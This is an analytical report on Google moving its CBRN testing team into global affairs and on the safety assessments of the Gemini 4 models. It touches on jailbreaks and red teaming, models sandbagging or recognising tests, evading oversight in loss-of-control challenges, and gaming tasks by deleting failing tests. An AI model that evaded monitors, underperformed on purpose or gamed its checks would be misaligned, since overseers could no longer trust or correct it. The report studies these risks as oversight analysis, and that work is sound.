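The last column is partly inference. Walker has led global affairs in recent years, and the head of such a division would normally report to the chief executive. But the published accounts of the move don't name the team's new manager or say whether Helen King, who led the team, moved with it.

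Google DeepMind's safety work may already have been tied to policy before the move. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography that was online by May 2026, gives Lue's title as vice president of "Frontier AI Global Affairs" at Google DeepMind. Lue, a lawyer, oversaw the laboratory's legal and public policy teams as well as its frontier safety and governance teams. If King's team was among these, it already worked under an executive who handled policy, and the transfer changed less than the headlines suggested.

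A shared manager matters most when testers and developers disagree. Suppose the testers want two more weeks with a model and the developers want to launch on Monday. When both groups were in the laboratory, Kavukcuoglu could have settled the disagreement quickly, but he was also responsible for the launch date. After the move, the two divisions have to reach an agreement or take the matter to Pichai.

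Pichai is less likely to care about one launch date, which should help the testers in a serious dispute. But few people will take a request for three more days of red teaming to Google's chief executive, so the developers, who control the models, may win more small disputes by default.

### Independence from the developers and from Google's interests

A tester can be independent of the people who build a model without being independent of the company that sells it.

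Testers are independent of the developers if nobody responsible for Gemini's performance or launch date can cut their budget, block their promotions or tell them to stop. Banks keep the staff who measure risk apart from the traders because a trader whose bonus depends on a deal is a poor judge of its dangers. The move probably made the testers more independent, because Kavukcuoglu, who was under pressure to deliver a late model, no longer manages the people whose results could delay it further.

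A different kind of independence, from Google's commercial and political interests, means that testers can report a bad result even if it would hurt sales or weaken Google's case with a government. No team on Google's payroll has much of this independence, but a team in global affairs may have less than most, because that division's job is to argue Google's case to governments. In July 2025, for example, Walker announced that Google would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and warned in the same statement that European rules risked slowing AI development there. That argument would be easier to make with reassuring test results than with alarming ones.

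This could matter even if nobody falsified a test. When Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, it reported that average red-teaming scores were modest and that some red teamers had obtained usable help with every stage of an attack. Both can be true, and a briefing for legislators could lead with either. The division's managers may also influence which risks the team studies next, how many specialists it hires and how much it publishes. Google publishes so few scores that outsiders would struggle to notice a gradual change in emphasis.

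Global affairs also has reasons to want accurate results. Its staff make assurances to regulators, and a disproved assurance is much worse for them than a model launching a month late. A lawyer sees a warning as a liability that the company should deal with now, while a product manager may see it mainly as a delay. This incentive is strongest when someone outside Google could discover a mistake, but Google's limited publication makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

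More independence from the developers is also of little use without access to their work, because developers who can't dismiss a tester can still limit what the tester examines.

### What the testers need from the developers

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind assesses "various checkpoints or versions of a model" before and after release, so the testers depend on the developers at every stage.

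| Stage of testing | What the testers need | What a delay puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios and writing questions | The developers' plans for tools, training data and release | Questions that match what the finished model can do |
| Quick benchmarks during training | Early checkpoints | Time to respond before the model reaches a threshold |
| Open-ended questions and red teaming | A nearly final version that rarely refuses | A reliable estimate of the model's ability |
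| Checks after further post-training | The new checkpoint and an account of what changed | A sound decision on whether to repeat the full assessment |
| Tests of the safeguards | The version Google intends to release | Time to repair safeguards that fail |

Testers need to know the developers' plans early because good questions can take longer to write than to run. Suppose specialists need a month to write and check 50 questions about planning a chemical synthesis with laboratory software. If the developers say at the start of training that the model will be able to use such software, the questions can be ready when the model is. If they say so a week before launch, the testers will probably have to use questions written for a model that only produces text. The framework says Google will seek to test models with the kinds of tools and computing time that people are likely to use with them,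 and testers can't do that well without knowing what those tools will be.

Google has more time to act if testers get each checkpoint promptly. In a hypothetical case, a model's score on a chemistry test rises by five points a week, a score of 80 would be dangerous, and Google needs four weeks to strengthen its safeguards. An alarm at 60 gives it exactly four weeks. If each checkpoint reaches the testers two weeks late, the newest model will already be at 70 when they see a score of 60, leaving Google only two weeks.

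The testers also need a version without the usual refusals. Suppose the ordinary version refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 of the other 50 right. If it had answered all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 40 to 90. Specialists can spend days looking for wording that gets past the refusals, but that leaves less time to find out how much the model knows. In 2024, Phuong said a few weeks of elicitation had raised a model's scores by roughly 30%, so losing weeks of that work can make a model look noticeably weaker than it is.

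Delays in giving testers a model matter more now that Google releases some updates only weeks apart. If testers receive a model two weeks late, they may have to test an earlier version and argue that the final one is similar. Google did this for the CBRN tests of Gemini 3 Pro when the AI responsibility team was still in the laboratory, so being close to the developers did not guarantee testers enough time with the final model.

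Google can make up for some of the new distance with rules. For example, it could require developers to send the team every major checkpoint on the day they save it. Rules cannot as easily cover what people learn by chance, such as from a remark over lunch that the new model has become surprisingly good at reading laboratory photographs. When Pichai moved responsibility staff into the laboratory in 2024, he said the changes would "strengthen the feedback loop between models, products, and users". By the same reasoning, moving staff out should weaken the part of that loop that runs through the developers, unless Google has put something in its place. Developers might also speak less freely about unfinished work to colleagues whose division deals with regulators.

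Security controls could be another obstacle, because a team that changes division may need new permissions. The framework's limits on who can reach unreleased model weights are sensible, but red teamers can usually work through an interface without access to the weights, so Google should be able to solve this problem if it wants to.

There is little direct evidence about what happened to the team's access. Blueprint for Free Speech relayed the staff's fears, and Daily News published an unsourced report about computing resources. Both accounts date from around the time of the announcement, when the staff could only predict the move's effects. Neither says that developers had withheld a model or a plan.

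Outside testers' experience suggests that working at a distance makes testing harder but not useless. In its transparency report to the OECD, Google (2025) said that the outside groups testing Gemini 1.5, including a government body, designed their own methods. Some worked full time and others one or two days a week. But these groups added to the work of an internal team that knew the model better. If that team becomes more like an outside group, Google will need someone else to supply that knowledge.

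### A framework without named teams

The framework does not guarantee the AI responsibility team a role. Version 3.1 assigns none of its five steps to a named team and leaves approval of a model's residual risk to "the appropriate governance function".

The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph. In it, Google DeepMind says that responsibilities for managing risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The company mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for passing concerns upwards, but doesn't say who carries out the reviews or who receives the concerns.

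*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version by a GovAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, calls this section thin. It says readers cannot tell from the section who makes each decision, who can stop a release, how a concern moves up the company, or how Google settles disagreements between its teams.

The most important of these questions is who can block a release. Suppose the testers believe that a new Gemini model has reached the CBRN critical capability level (CCL), and the developers believe it has not. If the testers can block the release, they can delay it until they are satisfied or someone finds better evidence. If they can only advise, a senior manager can side with the developers, conclude that the model is below the CCL and release it without a safety case. The testers' influence then depends on persuasion, which is harder from another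 division.

The researcher also noticed that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This made the framework a company-wide document four months before the transfer became public. The change meant that Google could move the team out of Google DeepMind without editing the framework, though there is no evidence that Google made it with the transfer in mind.

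Google must review the framework before the yearly deadline if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Staff who thought the transfer had damaged the CBRN tests could argue that it met this condition, but Google would decide whether it did.

### The review bodies Google has named elsewhere

Google has been more specific in other documents. Its February 2026 *Progress Report* says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Separate reviews cover the products Google builds with those models. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, named three councils that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold.

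| Body | Where it sits | What Google has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Could approve response plans under version 2.0; reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Could approve response plans under version 2.0, and reviewed how the laboratory carried out the framework |
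| Trust & Safety Compliance Council | Google | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Gives advice on long-term risks and opportunities |

The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate for the framework's "appropriate governance function", because Google can't release a model without the forum's approval. But approving a release and accepting a residual risk could be separate decisions. For instance, the Responsibility and Safety Council might have to accept a safety case before the forum considers the launch as a whole. Google described the forum before it published version 3.1 of the framework, changed the laboratory's leader and transferred the testers, so the arrangement may have changed.

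If the forum still approves releases, the people who run the CBRN tests now send their evidence to a body in a different division. This could work well if the testers have seats on the forum and can answer questions in person, but less well if they send a two-page summary for a product manager to explain.

Because of King's position, the move may also have changed the team's influence over the laboratory's decisions. In April 2025, Google DeepMind said that King, who led the testing team, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council jointly with Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer. The council reviewed safety cases. If King moved to global affairs and gave up that seat, the testers lost a say in the laboratory's decisions. If she kept the seat after moving, global affairs now has a say in them. She may also have stayed in the laboratory, in which case the team has a new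 leader whose influence there is unknown.

King told Axios in July that Google would not launch a model at a CCL without suitable protections. This leaves open who would make that decision and whether the testers could stop a launch.

### What the law requires in California and the EU

Google now also appears to rely on the framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The GovAI researcher noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a separate document for this purpose, but Google had not.

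California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The law does not specify which department should test models, who should approve a release or how independent the testers should be, so a general description like Google's may be enough to comply.

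If a developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 also requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Version 3.1 of Google's framework names no team, so Google could move 90 people without changing the text. If the framework had said that a Google DeepMind team would run the CBRN tests, Google would probably have had to explain the transfer publicly.

Other parts of the law may help the testers more. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which gives global affairs a legal reason to report test results fairly. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least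 quarterly. A tester in global affairs should therefore be able to get a concern to officers and directors without going through the division's managers. It is less clear how far these protections cover staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more detail from companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must define who oversees the management of severe risks, who carries it out, who supports and monitors it, and who checks that it works. One way to meet this duty is to follow an arrangement described in the code, under which the executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk assessment must not also be in charge of research or product development.

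On this point, global affairs fits the code better than the laboratory did. Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research and the Gemini app, while global affairs develops no models. But Google could have met the condition in other ways, such as appointing a chief risk officer inside the laboratory. The published accounts of the transfer do not give the code as a reason for it.

The code is also relevant to the staff's complaints. Signatories must give the people who manage these risks suitable funding, staff, computing power and access to information, and should give risk assessors enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions. Evaluation teams should have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and the code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days. Even with a reporting line that met the code, Google could fall short of it if developers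 gave testers a nearly finished model only a week before launch.

The EU's AI Office may know more than the public about which body Google means by the "appropriate governance function". A signatory's framework must explain how the company allocates these responsibilities, and the company must give the office an unredacted copy.

### The job listings of November 2026

In November 2026, about two months after the planned transfer, job listings still advertised CBRN jobs under the DeepMind name. This could mean that some or all of the testing had stayed at DeepMind, or that Google had reversed part of the move.

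There are more ordinary explanations. Because DeepMind's name attracts scientists, a recruiter might keep using it for a team that had moved to another division. Someone might also have reused an old advertisement without updating it. Several groups at DeepMind worked on CBRN risks before the transfer, including the frontier safety team, which could keep hiring even if every member of the AI responsibility team had left.

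The DeepMind name is only weak evidence of where the testing team sits, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there were a 90% chance that Google would advertise CBRN posts under that name if the testing had stayed in the laboratory, and a 60% chance if it had moved. Seeing the name should then raise an initial 50% estimate that the testing had stayed to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). The listings are a reason to doubt that all of Google's CBRN work left the laboratory, but only a weak reason to doubt that the 90 people did. An advertisement that placed the chemist or biologist under a named manager in either division would be much better evidence.

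### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's two main American rivals, have recently given outside evaluators ongoing access inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

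Under these arrangements, evaluators work closely with the developers but are not employed by the company they examine. Google's AI responsibility team also worked closely with the developers before the transfer, but it has always been part of Google. The outside evaluators depend on the company's continued cooperation and are too few to replace a large internal testing programme. Six people could not do the work of 90, and they may not include the chemists and biologists that CBRN tests require.

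An evaluator with standing access and the right to publish could report when the AI responsibility team asked for a checkpoint and when the developers supplied it. But Google told the OECD that outside groups report their results to its internal team and governance groups, and for Gemini 3 Pro the company published only its own summary of their findings.

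## October 2026: the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, about six weeks after its AI responsibility team was due to move to global affairs. In a safety report published with the release, Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for biological weapons. Google therefore had to rely on safeguards to address Argon's biological risks, whereas it had justified releasing Gemini 3 Pro mainly by arguing that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

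### A release in two stages

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* and said it would roll out soon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave it to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Two weeks later, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

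The public could therefore read the safety evidence on the day they got the model, which had not been true of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.7 Flash. The defenders got the model earlier, and Google needed at least a provisional judgement on biological risk before giving any of them access, because even the framework's exemption for small, low-risk releases requires a decision about the remaining risk.

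Even with the guardrails missing, the defenders might not be able to get help with biology. Google could lift the cyber safeguards and leave the biological ones in place, because a person looking for flaws in hospital software does not need advice on pathogens.

### Threat modelling and the biological threshold

Google DeepMind began the CBRN assessment with threat modelling, which identifies plausible attack scenarios. It then assessed Argon against the CCL and the lower tracked capability level (TCL).

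The framework has a single CCL for all four kinds of weapon, but Google reported a separate result for biology. A separate result is more informative than a combined one because a model may be far more capable in one science than another. It also lets Google put its strictest safeguards where the danger is greatest.

The biological result came from red teaming, in which Argon produced measurable gains in two scenarios over what an attacker could achieve with the web alone. By contrast, Google had judged that Gemini 3 Pro added little to what was already on the web.

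A gain is measurable if testers can distinguish it from chance, but it may still be too small to matter. Suppose experts grade plans for restoring an old car engine from 0 to 100. Plans made with the web average 40, and plans made with the web and a model average 52. If the grades are consistent enough, the 12-point improvement is real, but testers can't tell from it how many more engines would start.

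Google faces the same problem with more at stake, because the CCL depends on expected harm. In a hypothetical case, 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would injure 50,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the model.

- If the model raises the chance to 1 in 9,000, it adds about 11 expected injuries a year.
- If it raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, it adds 900 (20 × 50,000 × 0.0009).

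The same 12-point gain could be consistent with either figure, because nobody has enough data on real attacks to convert a gain in score into an estimate of harm. Better red teaming would reduce the uncertainty about the score much more than the uncertainty about the harm.

### What "cannot rule out" commits Google to

Google had used similar wording in August 2025, when it said it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL then in force. It ruled this out after further analysis. The wording describes the evidence at release, so Google could later reach a firmer conclusion about Argon in either direction.

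The framework's wording does not settle what to do when it is unclear whether a model has reached the CBRN CCL. A model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness if Google "cannot rule out" a particular danger, so doubt is enough. The CBRN CCL has no such phrase and applies to a model that "provides" uplift. A company that wanted to avoid the framework's duties could have argued that it had none until a model was proven to have reached the CCL.

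As a precaution, Google prepared a biological safety case, treating Argon like a model at the CCL. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, reviewers must accept such a model's remaining risk before external release, and the recommended security for its weights rises to Level 2+. Google did not have to prove that Argon was below the CCL before selling it.

King had promised in July that Google would not launch a model at a CCL without suitable protections. Less than three months later, keeping that promise depended on Argon's protections being good enough, which is harder for outsiders to judge than whether a model was launched.

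### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that Argon had reached the TCLs for the other three kinds of weapon. This is a stronger claim than ruling out the CCLs, because the CCLs are higher thresholds.

"Reasonable confidence" has no published probability. If it meant 95% for each kind of weapon, and the three judgements were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). They are probably not independent, since the same weakness in Google's methods could affect all three.

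Elicitation matters more for these results than for the biological one. Testers who fail to draw out a model's best work may wrongly conclude that it is safe, but poor elicitation is unlikely to create a false gain over the web. Google DeepMind covers elicitation in an overview for all risk areas and adds separate sections on it for cyberattacks and manipulation, but not for CBRN. Red teamers do much of the elicitation in CBRN themselves, and can rephrase a question, correct the model or point out a detail it left out. Experts had to steer Gemini 3.7 Flash in this way to get certain information.

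### Further question sets

Google also ran what it called "additional static evaluations", sets of questions that stay the same from one model to the next. Such questions had been a first, rough signal in the Gemini 3 Pro report, but in the Argon report they come after the threshold assessments. This order suggests that Google gave them a supporting role.

There are good reasons to rely less on multiple-choice benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that most published ones on biological risk have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. It found an exception in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio that Google had used on earlier models.

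Even that test has lost much of its value as a warning. In a report on an OpenAI model, SecureBio said Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model it had evaluated to outscore every human expert who took the test. The OpenAI model was the second, and it scored only 52%, so the questions are very hard for people too. Yet Google had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for CBRN. If beating every expert does not show that a model is near the CCL, an even higher score from Argon would add little. A low score would have been informative, but a model as capable as Argon was unlikely to get one.

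### Outside testing

Independent testers also examined Argon's CBRN capabilities, and Google DeepMind covered their work in a separate section. The Gemini 3 Pro report had included little about the testers' access.

The testing of OpenAI's next flagship is a useful standard for comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its work. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested several variants built on the same checkpoint, including one without biological safeguards.

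OpenAI protects the model by training it to refuse and by running separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio's access let it test an early variant with the classifiers off, and that variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, so a group that tested only those would have missed the weakness in the refusal training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

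No outside group appears to have published a comparable biology report on Argon, so readers have to rely on Google's account of what the independent testers concluded.

### Checks for a model that recognises a test

In the CBRN assessment, Google DeepMind also examined whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and whether it was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

These checks matter most for chemistry, where the main result was reassuring. If Argon had held back there, Google could have wrongly ruled out the TCL and released the model with too little protection. Holding back in the biological scenarios would mean Argon was more capable than the red teamers saw, which would give Google even more reason to require a safety case.

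A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it. Students, for example, usually try harder when they know they are being examined. Testers can look for a difference by giving the model equivalent questions in a setting that resembles a test and in one that resembles ordinary use, then comparing the scores.

### The safeguards and the biological safety case

Google DeepMind describes several layers of protection for Argon. Training shapes which requests the model answers, and further safeguards act while it is producing a reply. After launch, Google monitors use and can take action against accounts. Its trusted access programme, Fairwind, is for people whose legitimate work requires help that the ordinary product would block.

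Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose training and a classifier each stop 90% of dangerous requests when used alone. Together they let through one request in 100 if their failures are unrelated, but the figure could be close to one in ten if the same trick fools both.

Google evaluated the misuse safeguards in two ways. One was coverage evaluations, for both CBRN and cyberattacks, which test whether the safeguards apply to the full range of requests they are meant to catch. A filter that detects the names of dangerous substances but misses questions about equipment would have poor coverage, even if nobody tried to trick it.

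Google's tests of adversarial robustness covered jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Google assessed chemical and biological jailbreaks together, and considered both how severe they were and how well the safeguards resisted them.

Severity is a sensible addition, because a simple count of jailbreaks can mislead. One jailbreak might extract a single vague answer that is already in textbooks, while another might produce complete, accurate answers to almost any question. An attacker who needs help with many stages of a project would gain far more from the second. Just one jailbreak of that kind might be enough to undermine Google's safety case, which could still be sound if Google found 50 of the first kind.

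For biology, the safety case has to connect these results to the two scenarios in which Argon outperformed the web. Blocking most harmful requests overall is not enough, because much of the uplift remains if the safeguards stop every question about nine stages of an attack but miss the one stage where the model helps most. Reliably blocking that stage could remove most of the danger, even if some harmless background information gets through.

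Stricter safeguards can also hinder legitimate research, because vaccine researchers and attackers can ask some of the same questions. Google can reduce this problem by giving vetted scientists more access, but the safety of that access then depends on how well Google checks identities and how well the scientists secure their accounts.

### The US government review

Argon also went through a voluntary review by the US government. Such a review can draw on knowledge that a company lacks, much of it classified, especially about nuclear weapons and the intentions of real attackers. Because the review was voluntary, Google's participation is not evidence that the government had the power to stop the release, and completing the review does not amount to official approval.

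Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after President Trump gathered AI industry leaders to sign a joint safety agreement, according to גינזבורג (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet. The timing alone does not show that the agreement led to the review.

### Comparison with the Gemini 3 Pro report

The table compares the CBRN assessments of Gemini 3 Pro and Argon.

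| | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
| Thresholds | CCL and its alert threshold | CCL and the lower TCL |
| Biological result | Minimal uplift; below the alert threshold | CCL not ruled out |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear results | Minimal uplift | TCLs ruled out "with reasonable confidence" |
| Comparison with the web | Mainly saved time; little new information | Measurable gains in two biological scenarios |
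| Fixed questions | A first, rough signal | Additional evidence after the threshold assessments |
| Outside testing | Unnamed groups tested an earlier version | Independent testing, with its own section |
| Checks for underperformance | Automated in CBRN | A separate CBRN section, which also covers recognition of tests |
| Role of safeguards | A precaution | Necessary for the biological safety case |

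The Argon report is also much longer than the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 17 pages in July 2025. The Argon report's CBRN assessment alone fills about 12 pages, and its evaluation of misuse safeguards fills another eight.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) goes through the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two rival models item by item. It uses STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests, to examine which details of their methods developers include and omit. The same exercise would show better than page count whether Google's extra pages make Argon's results easier for outsiders to verify.

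### Why the transfer cannot explain the differences

The evidence does not suggest that the AI responsibility team's move caused the more cautious verdict, the longer report or the release of a more dangerous model.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Gemini 4 Argon is more capable than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had already reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL in August, while the testers were still in Google DeepMind. A more capable model could be expected to come closer to the CCL wherever the testers worked.

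The framework had also changed. Version 3.1 introduced the TCLs in April, so Google had to assess Argon against a threshold that did not exist when it tested Gemini 3 Pro. The new title, "Safety & Security Report", may also reflect legal pressure, since it resembles the "Safety and Security Model Report" that companies prepare under the EU's code of practice. Google would have had that reason to write a fuller document even if the team had not moved.

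The testing probably also took place both before and after the move. The EU code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If a round of that length had ended when Google announced Argon on 30 September, it would have begun on 2 September, about when the team was due to change divisions. The specialists would have chosen scenarios and written questions before the round began. Outside testing may have come later. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. If an outside tester received Argon 22 days before its general release, it would have started on 21 September.

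Google could separate some of these causes by running Argon's tests on Gemini 3 Pro. If the older model also showed gains over the web, better testing would explain part of the change. If it showed none, the new model's abilities would be the more likely explanation. Google would still learn little about the effect of the transfer, because tests it designed before September could produce their first results later.

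It is also unclear who ran the tests. None of the headings in the CBRN assessment refers to the team that carried it out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the public on the day of the release. King, who led the AI responsibility team, had signed the announcement of version 3.0 with Dragan a year earlier but did not sign this post. That may reflect the team's new place in the company, but a blog post's byline is weak evidence of who ran the tests.

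## October and November 2026: cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control tests, and the later Gemini 4 models

Besides its doubts about biology, Google DeepMind could not rule out from its tests that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for cyberattacks or the tracked capability level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness. Google released two more Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, over the next five weeks, but how it tested them is much less clear.

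### Twelve simulated cyberattacks

Argon completed all 12 simulated cyberattacks that Google DeepMind had it attempt from start to finish. The previous generation of Gemini had completed five. Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro above the alert threshold for cyberattacks but below the CCL. It could not say that Argon was below the CCL.

The number of completed attacks can jump from five to 12 after a fairly small improvement in each skill. Suppose every attack has five stages and the model must pass them all. If it passes each stage 84% of the time, it completes about 42% of attacks (0.84⁵), or five in 12. If it passes each stage 99% of the time, it completes about 95%.

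A perfect score also means the test is now too easy to show how capable the model is. A model that could complete only 78% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 12 (0.78¹²). But Argon might also be able to complete attacks much harder than any in the set. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of Google's simulated attacks in November 2025, and less than a year later Google needs harder tests again.

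Even a very hard simulation would not settle whether Argon has reached the CCL because, as with biology, Google would still have to turn a score into an estimate of expected harm.

### Who set the exam and who marked it

An outside analyst objected that Google had chosen the scenarios, run the tests and judged the score against a threshold it had written itself.

This objection is weaker for the cyber result than for most others, because the result was unwelcome to Google. If Google had wanted to reassure the public, it could have written harder scenarios and reported that Argon failed most of them. The case for releasing Argon now depends on its safeguards, and the objection is stronger there because Google tests those too.

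Google DeepMind describes independent testing for cyberattacks and manipulation as well as for CBRN risks, but here too the account of what the testers found is Google's own.

Discoveries in real software are easier to check. Kovacs reported that, according to Google, Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The software's maintainers can check this claim without relying on Google's tests. But one discovery does not show how often the model succeeds, and finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

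For the later models, Google also reported scores on cyber benchmarks written by other organisations, though it did the scoring itself. Google switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so another laboratory would have trouble repeating them with the public version of a model.

### Measuring manipulation in people

Testers can only measure a model's power to manipulate by seeing how it affects people who talk to it. They usually run an experiment like the one Google ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which compares volunteers who talk to a persuasive chatbot with others who read ordinary written arguments.

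In an invented example, 200 people read leaflets about whether a town should build a tram line, and another 200 discuss the question with a chatbot. Thirty people in the leaflet group (15%) change their minds, compared with 50 in the chatbot group (25%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18. The odds ratio, the measure Google has used, is about 1.9.

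Changing what people say in a survey is easier than changing what they do, and even signing a petition or making a donation is a small decision. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade volunteers to give up their savings, so testers have to guess how results about low-stakes choices carry over to the high-stakes choices the CCL covers. A single conversation also can't show how a chatbot could influence someone who has come to trust it over months.

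Mowshowitz argued that the Gemini 3 Pro experiment could not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The tram chatbot does nothing wrong, for example, if it wins people over with accurate passenger figures. Researchers might address this by comparing it with a second chatbot that is allowed to use only honest arguments.

Google DeepMind's threshold assessment for manipulation is the longest for any kind of misuse in the Argon report, at about 11 pages, compared with about five for CBRN and two for cyberattacks. But its evaluation of Argon's misuse safeguards covers only cyberattacks and CBRN. If Google had thought Argon might be at the manipulation CCL, the framework would have required evidence that the safeguards against manipulation worked. Leaving manipulation out suggests that Google placed the model below the CCL, as it had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

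### Stealth, situational awareness and loss of control

Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Google tests for it partly by measuring whether a model can understand its own situation and avoid oversight. Argon passed 14 of 15 such challenges, and Google could not rule out that the model had reached the TCL.

An early version of Gemini 3 Pro had passed only four of 15 such challenges in 2025. If Google used the same set for Argon, that model failed only one. Google's experts had relied on Gemini 3 Pro's weakness on these challenges when they judged that it was very unlikely to cause severe harm through deception, and they could not make the same argument about Argon.

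Passing the tests shows that Argon can do these things when a task calls for them, but not that it would try to escape oversight during ordinary work. To assess that risk, Google needs evidence about what Argon tends to do and whether Google's monitoring would catch an escape attempt.

Google DeepMind looked at both. It assessed whether Argon games its instructions, cheats or oversteps its authority. A coding model might, for example, delete a failing test when asked to make every test pass. Google also describes "AI control", which means monitoring a model's actions and blocking harmful ones without assuming the model can be trusted. It then combined the evidence in an 11-page assessment of the overall risk, which includes a section on its key assumptions. Publishing the assumptions is useful because critics can challenge each one separately.

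The threshold assessment for loss of control has no section on independent testing, unlike those for the three kinds of misuse. This makes the complaint that Google judges its own models more serious for loss of control than for cyberattacks. Outside testers might try challenges that Google's staff had not thought of, or find that Argon behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

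### Whether Argon speeds up AI research

The two CCLs for AI research concern full automation and much faster progress. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that Argon and similar tools were automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

These findings are compatible, because the parts of a project that people still do limit how fast it can go. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a research project, and a model makes coding five times as fast. The project now takes 68% of the original time (60% plus 8%), so it runs about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose what to try, wait for training runs and work out what the results meant.

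That limit disappears if models take over the remaining parts too. If people did only a tenth of the work and the rest took almost no time, the project would run ten times as fast. A finding that people "remain involved" is therefore reassuring only while they do a large share of the work.

Google has better evidence on this question than anyone outside the company because it can see how its own researchers use the model, but outsiders would find that evidence almost impossible to check. Google's staff may also misjudge how much the model speeds up their work, since a model that writes code in seconds can feel very helpful even if the researcher spends the afternoon correcting the code.

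### How defenders get a model without the cyber safeguards

A security engineer may need to write code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is dangerous. A criminal needs the same code, and a filter that checks only the request can't easily tell the two users apart. Google's Fairwind Program therefore checks the users and relaxes the filters for those it accepts.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that participants include organisations such as internet providers, which use the models to fix flaws in their own systems. Participants received Argon without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

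Defenders had Argon about 13 days before the public did, which is a short time for repairing software. If they found 100 flaws on the first day and fixed 5% of the remaining ones each day, about 51 would be left when the public got the model (100 × 0.95¹³). Their advantage should last longer than 13 days, because attackers must first get around the public version's safeguards.

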